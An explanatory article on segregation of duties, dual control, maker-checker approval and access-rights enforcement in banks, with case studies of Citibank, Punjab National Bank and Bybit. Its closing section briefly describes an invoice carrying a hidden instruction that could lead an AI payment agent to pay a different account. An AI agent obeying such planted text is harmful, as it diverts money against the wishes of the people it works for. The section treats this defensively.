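# Segregation of duties, dual control and mandatory leave in financial institutions

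## How banks divide a sensitive transaction among several people

Segregation of duties means giving the steps of a transaction to different people so that nobody controls it from start to finish. It is one of the safeguards that accountants call internal controls. Others used in banks include dual control, which requires two people to act together on a single step, and mandatory leave, which keeps an employee in a sensitive post away from work, usually for two weeks, while a colleague does the job. Banks rely on these controls because their staff handle other people's money every day, often in amounts that no employee could repay, and because a job interview cannot establish how a clerk would act if he were in debt ten years later.

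The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises commercial banks and gives its examiners a standard for judging all of these controls. Under its *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2021), control is good when nobody can make a serious error or commit a serious fraud without others finding out in good time. The standard therefore allows for some thefts, provided they are discovered promptly.

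### The duties that banks keep apart

The five most important functions to separate are authorizing a transaction, executing it, recording it in the books, holding the asset, and reconciling the records. Authorizing means deciding that the transaction should happen, and executing means carrying it out, for instance by keying and sending a payment. The asset may be cash in a vault or securities in an account, and accountants call holding it custody. Reconciling means comparing two independently kept records of the same thing and explaining every difference. Lists of these functions vary in length. *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and writes control standards for them, uses three headings: authority, custody and accounting.

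Banks separate custody of cash from record-keeping to make theft harder to conceal. If a cashier whose only duty is to hold the vault key takes $10,000, the next count will fall short of the ledger. A ledger clerk without a key can falsify the records but cannot take the cash. Someone who does both jobs can take the cash and enter a withdrawal that no customer made, so that the count agrees with the ledger. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, explains in *Internal Control* (2001) that segregation reduces the opportunity to "commit and conceal" fraud or errors.

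Other combinations of duties allow similar fraud. An employee who both authorizes and executes can pay her own company and supply the approval that makes the payment look proper. One who authorizes and records can grant a loan to a borrower who does not exist, then enter repayments that never arrived. One who executes and reconciles can send money, leave it off the books, and explain the discrepancy as a timing difference. Combining recording and reconciling is also risky, even though neither involves handling cash, because most of the money in a bank consists of entries. A clerk who does both can add $10,000 to a friend's balance, giving the friend a claim on the bank that no one else is in a position to notice.

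Banks do routinely combine one pair of duties. A teller holds a drawer of cash and also pays customers out of it. The bank can accept this as long as other people keep the ledger and count the drawer.

Dividing a task between two people may not provide an independent check if one works for the other. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a manager who is the only person who signs a bank's cheques, and whose assistant prepares the monthly reconciliation of the account. Even if the assistant is able and honest, examiners are to treat the reconciliation as if the manager had done it. Nobody has a reliable test of whether a given subordinate would stand up to a given boss, so examiners consider only the assistant's position.

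The reasoning behind dividing duties is far older than electronic payments. Hellenistic Egypt had one set of officials to collect taxes and another to supervise the collectors. Italian merchants used double-entry bookkeeping by the fourteenth century, and the friar Luca Pacioli described it in a book printed in Venice in 1494. The bookkeeper records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so the totals don't balance if one entry is missing. This exposes slips, but a dishonest bookkeeper can falsify both sides by the same amount. Accountants therefore gave related books to different clerks, so that each clerk's ordinary work checked another's. They called this arrangement "internal check", and it is now considered part of internal control.

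### A wire transfer of 5 million dollars

Suppose a manufacturer owes $5 million for a new production line, and its treasurer asks the company's bank to wire the money to the seller. The bank will use Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. A single Fedwire payment can be anything from one dollar to one cent less than $1 billion, according to *Wire Transfers* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) procedures for its examiners. Settlement is immediate, final and irrevocable, so anyone who wants to stop a wrong payment must do so before the bank sends it.

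The first person involved is a security administrator, who never sees the order but decides which employees can enter wires, which can approve them, and up to what amount. The administrator cannot send money alone through the normal process, but could create a fictitious employee or give a real one two logins, which would let that employee approve her own wires. The FDIC therefore wants access rights to be set by someone who neither originates nor approves payments. Its examiners check the list of users for people with more than one set of credentials and for people who have left the bank.

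The treasurer's request reaches an account officer by telephone, on a signed form or through an online system. The officer logs it and confirms that the treasurer is on the customer's list of authorized signers. A bank employee then makes a call-back, telephoning the customer on a number the bank already holds to ask whether the request is genuine. For written requests, the FDIC has examiners ask whether the bank does more than compare signatures. An account officer acting alone could invent an instruction from a customer who seldom reads statements. A call-back by the same officer would not prevent this, which is a good reason to have someone else make the call.

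Next, an operator in the wire room, the unit that sends and receives wire transfers, keys in the amount, the receiving bank and the seller's account number. The operator could change the account number to a friend's or key in an order that no customer requested. But the system holds the order as pending, and the operator cannot release it.

A second employee now checks the pending order against the original request for accuracy and authorization, then sends it on. Banks call this four-eyes approval, or maker-checker: one person prepares an action and a second must approve it before it takes effect. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common examination standards for US supervisors, describes the routine in *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, with the order passing to a second terminal before it goes to the Federal Reserve. If five million dollars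 exceeds this employee's approval limit, an officer with a higher limit must sign too. The bank also confirms that the manufacturer has enough money or credit to cover the transfer. A checker who cannot enter orders cannot steal alone, but the control can fail if she approves orders without reviewing them or colludes in a theft.

Once the payment is released, the Federal Reserve moves 5 million dollars from the sending bank's account to the receiving bank's within moments, and the receiving bank credits the seller. Software at the sending bank makes two matching entries, reducing both the manufacturer's deposit and the bank's own balance at the Federal Reserve by 5 million. An accountant maintains the ledger and can post corrections to it. The accountant could therefore shift the charge to another customer's account, but cannot send a wire.

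At the end of the day a reconciler, who cannot enter, release or post payments, compares the bank's own records with the Federal Reserve's statement of the bank's account. Every wire in one should appear in the other. The messages are also numbered in sequence, so if 412 and 414 are on file, somebody must account for 413. The FDIC asks for reconciliation against independent sources of information, and the Federal Reserve's statement is a good one because nobody at the bank writes it. A reconciler working alone could ignore a discrepancy, but because he plays no part in making the payment or keeping the books, he gains nothing by doing so unless a colleague is paying him.

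Reconciliation catches only frauds that make the records disagree. If the operator and the checker sent 5 million dollars and kept it out of the ledger, the statement would show a payment missing from the books, and the bank would know by evening. If the account officer forged the request at the outset, the records would all agree because they would all describe the same forged payment. Only the customer could say that it was wrong, so the bank has to rely on the call-back to detect the forgery. If the call-back fails, the customer may still notice the payment later on its own statements.

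Few large banks now retype each order by hand. The OCC's *Payment Systems* (2021) observes that banks often process a large share of such payments with little or no manual intervention. The FFIEC, by contrast, was describing a personal computer with two printers, one for outgoing messages and one for incoming. Automation moves the sensitive decisions toward whoever sets the access rights, the limits and the templates for recurring payments. Those decisions still need to be divided, and the FDIC's more recent procedures still keep setup, origination and approval separate.

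### Two people on one step, and one person on each

Segregation of duties assigns different steps of a transaction to different people, while dual control requires two people for the same step. Under segregation, for example, an operator enters a wire and a reconciler checks it that night. The classic example of dual control is a vault with two combinations, where each of two employees knows one. The OCC lists the two controls separately in its questionnaire for examiners, and a bank can easily have one without the other. Two employees who open the vault together and also keep the cash ledger together are under dual control, but they can jointly steal money and hide the theft. A bank may also keep its operators, accountants and reconcilers strictly separate but let one operator release a payment alone, in which case it would discover a theft that evening, after the money had left.

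That last case shows why accountants also sort controls by timing. Preventive controls stop an unwanted event before it occurs, and detective controls find it afterwards, soon enough to do something about it. Dollar limits, the call-back and the second approval are preventive. Reconciliation is detective, and so is mandatory leave, since a stand-in may come across what the absent employee was hiding. The GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they generally cost less, and to strengthen and speed up detection where prevention is impossible. For a bank, the right balance depends on the type of fraud. Reconciliation has a new chance each month to catch a scheme that needs a monthly false entry, but it can find a single irrevocable wire only after it is too late to stop the payment.

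Banks also divide trading among three offices. The front office makes the trades, the middle office measures risk and profit independently of the traders, and the back office confirms, settles and records the trades. Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after it let one man in Singapore run both the trading and the back office.

All of this assumes that the people in separate posts do not collude, meaning that those who are supposed to check each other do not cooperate in wrongdoing. The GAO says that collusion means segregation cannot absolutely prevent management from overriding controls. Separation does raise the number of people a thief must recruit, any of whom may refuse or talk. But that number can be smaller than the number of posts suggests. The Federal Reserve warns examiners about offices staffed by members of one family, branches dominated by a strong personality,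 and supervisors who rely too heavily on their assistants. It also warns that a written procedure provides no control if nobody follows it. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) adds that banks should not rely on any single control to prevent fraud.

A small bank may not have enough employees to fill the separate posts. In many institutions, wire transfers are a part-time task for one or two people. The bank then needs a compensating control, a substitute safeguard used where full separation is impractical. The FFIEC suggests rotating duties and reviewing payment orders internally. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions (member-owned lenders), accepts in *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017) that a credit union with few staff may have a member of its board or supervisory committee approve wires. Some substitutes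 are informal. In a small bank where the managers sign the cheques and know what each expense is for, the Federal Reserve considers irregularities by junior staff unlikely even if one employee otherwise controls the payments. This does not guard against irregularities by the managers, because nobody in that arrangement checks them.

AI developers have a related problem with model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Some employees need access to the weights to do their work, and any of them might misuse it. People who guard weights look to banks because banks have long experience of trusting people with valuable things while limiting what each can do alone. However, copying a file leaves no shortfall for a reconciler to find, as stealing a deposit would.

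## Dual control and maker-checker approval of payments

A wire is final once Fedwire settles it, so the second employee's approval is the bank's last chance to stop a wrong payment without another party's help. The protection that maker-checker approval adds depends on how the checker reviews the maker's order before approving it and on what her screen shows.

### From the maker's entry to the log

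The maker enters the payment from the customer's instruction and attaches the instruction to the entry. When he submits the entry, the software records his name and the time, and locks it against changes. Without the lock, he could change the account number after the checker had approved the payment, and her approval would cover a payment she had never seen. A well-designed system therefore cancels all approvals whenever anyone edits the entry.

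The checker can compare the maker's entry with the customer's instruction by eye. This is quick, but people tend to see the figure they expect. Independent re-keying is a stricter check in which the software hides the maker's figures, the checker types the amount, currency and account number from the instruction, and the software holds the payment unless the two versions match. Two people seldom make the same typing error, so re-keying catches most such errors. It does not detect a forged instruction, because both employees will type the same forged account number.

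Approval limits determine who may act as checker. A bank might let a clerk approve up to $100,000 and a manager up to $1 million, and require two officers above that. A maker could avoid the officers by splitting $5 million into fifty payments of $100,000, so the bank also needs limits on the total per day and per recipient. Some changes that have no amount also need a second approval. For example, a new account number in the template for a monthly payment can divert more money than a single wire.

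The call-back to the customer is the only step that tests the instruction itself rather than the bank's copy of it. An impostor who has persuaded the bank to change the customer's telephone number will answer the call himself, so the bank also needs to check changes to contact details. The caller should ask the customer to state the amount and the recipient, because a busy treasurer may say yes to anything the caller reads out.

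After the last approval, the software releases the payment or holds it for an officer whose only role is to release payments. A log records who entered, viewed, changed, rejected and approved the order, and when. Nobody who makes or checks payments should be able to edit the log. An auditor can use it to find patterns that would not be visible in any single payment, such as a checker who approves every order two seconds after opening it.

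### Vaults and divided keys

Two employees open a vault under dual control together, each dialling one combination while the other looks away. They stay together until the vault is shut again, and both sign the register. The bank names a substitute for each of them in case of illness, but must make sure that no substitute ever learns both combinations. Employees usually defeat this control as a favour to each other, for example when one wants to go to lunch and tells the other the combination.

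Armed forces apply a stricter form of dual control to nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile control centre, the slots for the two launch keys are too far apart for one officer to reach both. The US Air Force also requires each of the two people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A bank employee who turns her key without understanding what her colleague is doing cannot check that it is correct.

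Split knowledge applies dual control to secrets, so that no single person ever knows a whole cryptographic key. Banks protect card PINs and payment messages with these keys, which are long random numbers, and anyone who knows a key can read or forge the messages it protects. Cutting a key in half is a poor way to split it, because someone who holds half of a key with 128 binary digits has only 64 left to guess, which reduces the number of possibilities from 2^128 to 2^64.

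Banks instead make two components, each as long as the key. The first component is random. The second has a 1 wherever the key and the first component differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the key is 1011 and the first component is 0110, the second is 1101. Combining the two components by the same rule gives back 1011. A person who holds only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a second component that would produce it.

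Each custodian enters one component of the key, out of sight of the other, into a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. The device combines the components internally and displays a short check value computed from the key, so the custodians can confirm they loaded the key correctly without seeing it. The method's weakness is that losing either component means losing the key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a remedy in 1979. To let any two of five custodians recover a secret number, draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give each custodian one point on the line. Any two points fix the line and therefore the secret. One point alone fits a line through every possible secret. A parabola raises the requirement to three custodians, and so on, with one more custodian for each higher power in the curve. (Practical systems do this with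 whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so that a single point gives away nothing.)

Both methods assemble the whole key on one machine when it is used, so whoever controls that machine can copy the key. In a multi-signature scheme, each person signs the instruction with a separate key, and the system acts once it has counted enough valid signatures, so the keys are never brought together.

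### Citibank: several reviewers, one mistake

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead paid off the whole balance of Revlon's loan with its own money. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described the error in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022). Citibank administered the loan for the lenders, some of whom were exchanging their share for a new loan. In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, the easiest way to handle the exchange was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", an internal account from which no money leaves the bank.

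Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye". The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. By default, Flexcube would send the principal out of the bank. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that preventing this required changing three separate fields. The maker changed only one, which all three men believed was enough, so the checker and the manager saw the entry they expected and approved the payment. The screen displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave.

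Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Many lenders had a strong reason to refuse, because they had just received 100% of face value for a loan that was trading at 20% to 30%. Traders thought Revlon was deeply insolvent. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders returned about $385 million and others kept more than $500 million. Furman ruled for the lenders in February 2021. The appeals court vacated his judgment in September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, more than two years after the error, according to Law360's case file *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

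An example with invented figures shows why an extra reviewer helped so little. Suppose that makers get one payment in 1,000 wrong and that each reviewer misses one error in ten. If the reviewers' misses are independent, one wrong payment in 10,000 gets past the first reviewer and one in 100,000 gets past the second. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a belief about the software that the whole department shares, so that no reviewer catches them. One payment in about 1,800 then goes out wrong with one reviewer and one in about 2,000 with two, so the second reviewer adds almost nothing. Someone from another department, or a different kind of check, would have a better chance of catching the shared errors.

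In April 2024, Citibank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, reported the sequence from an internal account and people who knew of the incident. A sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, and the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official checked the entry and also missed the error, which a shared misunderstanding cannot explain.

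The sum was more than thirty times the bank's total assets, so anyone could have seen that it was wrong without understanding Flexcube or Brazil. Most likely, the official did not really read the amount. A software rule that rejected absurdly large amounts would have stopped the entry without any checker.

Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed that the bank's balances looked wrong. The bank reversed the entry some hours later, and no money went out. Citibank said that its detective controls had worked and would also have stopped any outgoing funds. That is a fair defence of the system as a whole, but not of the approval. Gandel and Franklin also saw an internal report of ten near misses of $1 billion or more at the bank in 2024 and thirteen in 2023. Former regulators and risk managers told them that this was unusual, but banks do not have to report near misses, so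 nobody can compare Citibank's figure with its rivals'.

The OCC had already found wider faults at Citi in 2020, when it said the bank's risk management, internal controls and data governance fell short of what its size and complexity required (quoted in Butcher, *This could be good news for Citi people*). The OCC and the Federal Reserve fined Citi a further $136 million in 2024 for failing to fix the problems. In October 2026 the bank was still under the resulting orders and hoped to submit an audit by early 2027 that would persuade regulators to lift them, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

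### Punjab National Bank: two logins and an empty ledger

The Citibank reviewers were honest and separate people. At Punjab National Bank, a large, majority state-owned Indian bank, investigators allege that one official could act as both maker and checker. They also allege that the payment system was not linked to the ledger, and that such a link would have exposed him.

In *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi*, Westminster Magistrates' Court heard evidence in 2020 and 2021 on how Punjab National Bank should have issued letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that let an importer borrow from a foreign bank. The importer applies with invoices and shipping papers. The head of the branch approves the guarantee if the importer has a large enough credit limit, and otherwise demands a cash deposit of 110%. Staff then send the guarantee to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the interbank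 messaging network. They also enter it in Punjab National Bank's ledger and charge a commission. If the importer fails to repay the foreign bank, Punjab National Bank has to.

Punjab National Bank's own investigators counted 1,208 guarantees that a Mumbai branch had issued for the jeweller Nirav Modi's companies between 2011 and 2017 without entering them in the ledger. Sending a SWIFT message did not create a ledger entry, so a guarantee could bind the bank without appearing in its books. The foreign banks that received the messages had no reason to doubt them, since they did come from Punjab National Bank.

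A deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, issued most of the guarantees at the centre of the case. India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) said in court documents described by Astro Awani that his passwords let him both send a message and act as the second person on it, and that a more junior official could sometimes do the same. The Tribune reported that Shetty told investigators he had illegally obtained a high-level password and shared it with people at Modi's company, so if his account is right, the customer could approve its own guarantees.

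The paper records were also missing, so a later checker would have had nothing to compare with the messages. An employee of Modi's group stated that he delivered the original documents to Shetty and collected them again four to seven days later. Another clue was the low commission. The bank should have charged about 2.4 billion rupees on the 150 guarantees still outstanding, but it charged 78 million. Such a shortfall is easy to overlook when the ledger does not record the transactions that should have produced the income.

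New guarantees kept the old ones from causing trouble by raising money to repay earlier loans. The branch's chief manager stated that all the money from the eight guarantees in the bank's first complaint was used this way. Shetty retired in May 2017. In January 2018 Modi's firms asked for about $50 million of new guarantees, and a manager told a colleague to demand the full amount in cash. The staff then learned of eight guarantees that were about to fall due but were not in the ledger. The bank complained to the CBI on 29 January and put its loss at about $44 million. Within four weeks it had found the 150 guarantees, worth just over $1 billion.

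Comparing the SWIFT messages with the ledger would have revealed the first missing entry years earlier. According to Firstpost, the CBI's charge sheet alleges that the bank never made this comparison despite repeated warnings from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. It also accuses senior executives of misleading the central bank in October 2016. According to a Reuters report in Firstpost, a general manager prepared a reply, which an executive director approved, saying that SWIFT messages went out only after staff had made the ledger entries.

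These remain allegations. The London court found that Modi had a case to answer, which is not a conviction. Modi told the bank in February 2018 that it had granted him the facility for eight years and then withdrawn it abruptly. Investigators put the alleged fraud at about $2 billion, counting the companies of his associate Mehul Choksi. The High Court in London refused in March 2026 to reopen the extradition case, but Modi was still in Britain that July, according to IANS in *Nirav Modi Extradition After UK Legal Proceedings End* (2026).

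### Bybit: a false picture on the screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.46 billion on 21 February 2025 even though its approvers were separate people with separate keys. It kept the money in a multi-signature wallet that needed at least three signers. The thieves altered the web page where the signers read what they were signing, and stole none of the keys.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the theft for the security firm NCC Group. The attackers got into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. From there they changed Safe's web page so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. On the day of the theft, the signers saw a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets, but the request that reached their keys gave the attackers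 control of the wallet. An interim report by the forensic firm Sygnia also traced the attack to the developer's machine, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

Signers in such schemes usually keep their keys on small separate devices that can show the request again before they sign. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Fierman, a researcher at the analysis company Chainalysis, told Communications of the ACM that Bybit's signers approved the false request without verifying its full details on these devices. Even a careful signer might have approved it. Rivas and colleagues found that the genuine and false requests would have looked much alike on such a device, as strings of code that few people can read, and that Bybit had properly signed a request of similar form the month before.

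The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts that Bybit's staff noticed the theft only after the money had moved. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean state hackers. When Communications of the ACM covered the case, investigators had recovered or frozen about $40 million, less than 3% of the total. Requiring five or ten signers would have made no difference if they all relied on the same web page.

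### What a checker must see

A checker's approval protects the bank against the maker only if some of the checker's information comes from another source. The checker needs to receive the customer's original instruction by a route the maker cannot alter, and should refuse the payment if the instruction is missing. For a large or unusual payment, the checker also needs the result of a call-back made by someone other than the maker or checker.

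The checker needs to see the effect of the payment as well as the entries on the form. Citibank's reviewers looked at a field that named the wash account. A line reading "$894 million will leave the bank tonight" would have contradicted what they believed, and they could have understood it without knowing how Flexcube worked. The software has to compute that line from the exact instruction it is about to carry out, because a line copied from the maker's description would repeat any mistakes or lies in it.

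Where the sums justify it, the display must be independent. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet whose requests a person can read on a separate device. They also suggest an automatic service that checks each request against preset rules, such as one that lets the wallet send money only to two known addresses. Fatigue and expectation don't affect these checks, but someone who can change the rules could bypass them, so any rule change also needs two people.

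The two approvals must also come from two different people. The bank has to set up logins and roles in its software so that each login belongs to one person and nobody can approve a payment they entered. There must be no way to send a payment without both approvals. If a message can commit the bank without an entry in the ledger, somebody outside the payments team has to compare the messages with the ledger every day.

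The checker has to be willing and able to reject orders. She needs enough time to check each one, which takes staff hours, and enough standing to refuse someone senior. She also has to be honest, and experiments give some reason to doubt that two people are always more honest than one. A bank can test part of this by occasionally adding a false order to the queue, with its release blocked, and counting how many the checkers approve.

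## Enforcing separation through access rights in bank software

A bank's procedures manual may forbid employees to approve payments they entered, but an employee who ignores the manual can still do so unless the software blocks the approval. To enforce the rule in software, the bank has to translate it into permissions, each of which is the right to perform one operation, such as entering a wire or releasing it. Large banks usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "wire operator", and give each employee one or more roles, an arrangement engineers call role-based access control. The software allows an operation only if one of the employee's roles includes it.

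Part of a separation rule can be lost when a bank puts it into software, because the manual describes people and transactions, which the software has to express as logins and roles.

### Clark and Wilson's model

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published a model of how software could enforce commercial controls. At the time, most computer security research served the armed forces, which mainly wanted to keep secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that nobody can falsify the records, and that accountants had long known how to protect it. The paper prompted a workshop that October, and the proceedings appear in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

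In the model, constrained data are the records that a bank must keep correct, such as account balances. Nobody can change them except by running a certified procedure, which is a program that someone has examined and found to keep the records consistent. A certified transfer procedure always debits one account by the amount it credits to another, so a clerk cannot use it to create a balance from nothing. Anything from outside, such as the details a clerk types in from a customer's letter, is unconstrained, and a certified procedure must validate or reject it. Each procedure also writes to a log that nobody can erase.

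Each access right is a triple of user, procedure and data, such as (Asha, enter wire, pending orders). An ordinary operating system might record only that Asha can write to the pending orders file, which would let her alter it with any program she liked. The triple restricts her to the one procedure. Someone must certify that the whole list of triples keeps duties separate, and whoever certifies a procedure or edits its list of users may not run it.

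Certified procedures cannot establish that a record is true. They will make balanced entries for a loan to a borrower who does not exist. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by the Purdue University computer scientists Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, quotes Clark and Wilson's answer to this problem. Computers normally have no sensors to check the outside world, so a business has to split each operation among different people and rely on their separate knowledge of it.

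### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation bars anyone from holding two conflicting roles, while dynamic separation lets a person hold both but not use both on the same transaction. In a wire room with three staff, a bank using static separation might name one maker and two checkers, and nobody could enter a wire when the maker was ill. With dynamic separation, all three can enter and approve wires, and the software blocks anyone from approving an order they entered.

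Static separation is easier to audit, because an auditor can test it from a list of employees and roles before anyone sends a payment. Dynamic separation works better when staff are absent, but the software must keep a history of each order and check it at every step.

Some products offer a weaker rule, which stops an employee from switching on two roles at the same time. The database company Sybase gives the example of someone who is both a senior auditor and an equipment buyer. The rule limits what an employee can do by accident, but Li and colleagues point out that it does not separate duties. An employee can log in as maker, enter a payment, log out, then log in as checker and approve it. The American standard for role-based access control nevertheless names this rule "dynamic separation of duty", so a bank that buys software because of this name may not get the protection it expects.

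### A policy for any number of people

Li and colleagues define a general static policy by the permissions a task needs, p₁ to pₙ, and the smallest number of people, k, who should be able to complete it. The policy holds if no group of fewer than k users together has all n permissions. It is enough to test groups of k − 1, since a smaller group cannot hold more. If P(u) stands for the permissions of user u, then for every choice of k − 1 users:

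P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) does not contain {p₁, …, pₙ}

With k = 2, nobody can do the task alone. With k = 3, two colluding employees are still one short.

Suppose a bank wants three people on every large wire, which someone must enter, approve and release. Four employees hold these rights:

| Employee | Role | Enter | Approve | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Clerk | Yes | | |
| Ben | Supervisor | | Yes | |
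| Chloe | Release officer | | | Yes |
| Dan | Holiday cover | Yes | | Yes |

The bank has declared every pair of roles incompatible. Each employee holds only one role, so the report of conflicts is empty. Yet Dan can enter a wire, Ben can approve it and Dan can release it. Of the six possible pairs of employees, only Ben and Dan can do this, and neither can do it alone, so the policy would also pass a test with k = 2. The fault is in the holiday-cover role, which combines two jobs. Removing either permission from that role would fix the policy, as would a dynamic rule that nobody may perform two steps on the same wire.

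Li and colleagues give a similar example from purchasing, where the policy also requires three people. One employee can confirm deliveries and authorize payment. Another can record invoices and also place orders, because the quality-control role happens to include that right. Together, the two can complete a purchase without a third person.

### How hard the policy is to check

Li and colleagues proved that checking such policies is coNP-complete. If someone identifies a group of employees that violates a policy, it is easy to confirm the violation by adding up the group's permissions. But nobody knows a fast general method for establishing that no such group exists, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve set covering, the well-known hard problem of determining whether a limited number of sets can together include every item on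 a list, where the items here are permissions and each set is the permissions one employee holds.

The result is less of a problem for banks than it sounds. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Testing a two-person policy there means checking each user once. A three-person policy requires checking about 800 million pairs, which is still manageable, and a four-person policy about 10.7 trillion groups of three. A shortcut is available when the task needs few permissions. Three permissions can occur in only seven combinations, and a second employee with the same combination adds no new permissions to a group, so the computer has to compare at most seven kinds of employee. A bank can therefore check its payment policies directly, however many staff it has.

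Many banks instead keep a list of incompatible roles and check that nobody holds two that conflict. This is quick because the software only has to check an employee who receives a new role. But the bank must first establish that the list enforces the policy. Li and colleagues proved that verifying this is also coNP-complete, even for a two-person policy and a list of simple pairs. The 1,300 roles at the European bank make 844,350 pairs, and a manager who judges them one by one can easily overlook the combined access that several harmless-looking roles give.

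The bank needs to verify the list again only when the contents of a role change, and standard software for solving logical formulas handles many of these verification problems well. Li and colleagues also show how to generate a list from the policy so that it doesn't need to be verified afterwards. A sensible bank would use the list to block bad assignments immediately and run the direct check overnight to find what the list missed.

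The difficulty persists in newer systems. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied next-generation access control, which grants rights according to attributes of users and data, and found the corresponding safety problem coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm was much faster than brute force under realistic conditions, but came close to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes.

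### Job changes, administrators and emergencies

Employees accumulate access rights as they change jobs. A wire operator who becomes an approver will complain if she cannot approve wires, but nobody complains if she can still enter them, and her old team may welcome the help. If the conflicting rights are in separate systems, neither user list shows both. The safest practice is to remove all of an employee's old rights before granting new ones, as if she had left and been rehired.

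Even that leaves a gap when an employee changes roles. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses the right to order and then gains the right to authorize payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both rights at once. The bank has to finish or reassign his open orders before he moves, or keep a record of the orders he placed and use it to block him from paying for them. It cannot remove the knowledge he gained in his old role. Jérôme Kerviel, whose concealed trades cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had earlier worked in the offices that processed trades.

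An administrator who assigns roles can give himself one, use it for ten minutes and remove it before anyone checks who holds which roles. Clark and Wilson's rule forbids this, but the software enforces the rule only if it requires a second person to approve each change. The log of changes should go to a machine the administrator does not control. Some database engineers can do more damage because they can edit the ledger's tables directly, where the banking application's roles do not restrict them.

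A service account is a login that a program uses, for instance to carry payments from the accounting system to the wire system each night. Its password may sit in a file that several engineers can read, and its permissions tend to be broad because narrow ones would interrupt the job whenever someone changed what it does. An engineer who can enter payments and knows the password of a service account that approves them can complete both steps alone, because the software treats the two logins as different users. Gokulnath Shetty allegedly exploited the same weakness at Punjab National Bank by acting as both maker and checker. To test the policy properly, the bank must add each service account's permissions to those of everyone who can use it.

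Break-glass access lets staff skip normal approval in an emergency and leaves a log for later review. A bank might need it when the payment system fails at night and the administrator who could repair it is on a plane. Typically, an engineer states the reason and receives a temporary password, while the software alerts other staff and records the session. Access ends after a few hours, and someone outside the engineer's team compares the recording with the stated reason.

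While emergency access is active, the bank relies on detecting misuse instead of preventing it. That is reasonable for restarting a server but dangerous for an irrevocable wire transfer, so the emergency account should be able to repair the payment system but not send payments. If engineers use the emergency account every week, their ordinary rights probably don't fit their work, and reviewers will soon stop reading the recordings.

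### Periodic access review

Banks periodically review access rights to find those no longer needed, usually more often for powerful accounts. Staff extract the users and their rights from each system and compare them with the personnel records to find logins with no matching person. Each manager then receives a list of her staff's rights and confirms or rejects each one. An administrator removes the rejected rights, and someone else should check that they are gone.

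The manager who reviews access rights has little incentive to remove them, because removing one that someone needs brings an angry telephone call, while leaving an unnecessary one usually has no visible consequence. She may also face 300 lines of codes she does not understand, and the easiest response is to confirm them all. It helps to translate the codes into plain language, show when each employee last used each right, and remove any right she does not actively confirm.

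Reviewing access by department also hides risky combinations of rights held by people in different departments, because each manager sees only an employee with unremarkable access. Someone responsible for wire transfers as a whole needs a list of everyone who can enter, approve or release them. The reviewer should also see the log of access changes, because a list taken on the last day of the quarter will not show a role that an administrator held for ten minutes mid-quarter.

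### AI agents as users

AI agents, which use an AI model to choose and carry out actions, are a new kind of user on these lists. They may initiate payments, submit trading orders and approve credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore. An examiner can certify the steps of a conventional program in advance, but an agent chooses its own steps, and text that it reads can influence the choice. A dishonest supplier might therefore send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different account. One way to apply Clark and Wilson's model is to treat the agent's output as unconstrained data, which a certified procedure must check before it can affect the ledger.

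Singapore's central bank and financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a similar framework on 3 July 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that it covers what an AI agent may do, how the bank assesses each proposed action before execution, and what records it keeps. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework is not a supervisory expectation and that MAS has not committed to making it mandatory. In November 2025, MAS also began consulting on broader AI risk guidelines, which will cover agents.

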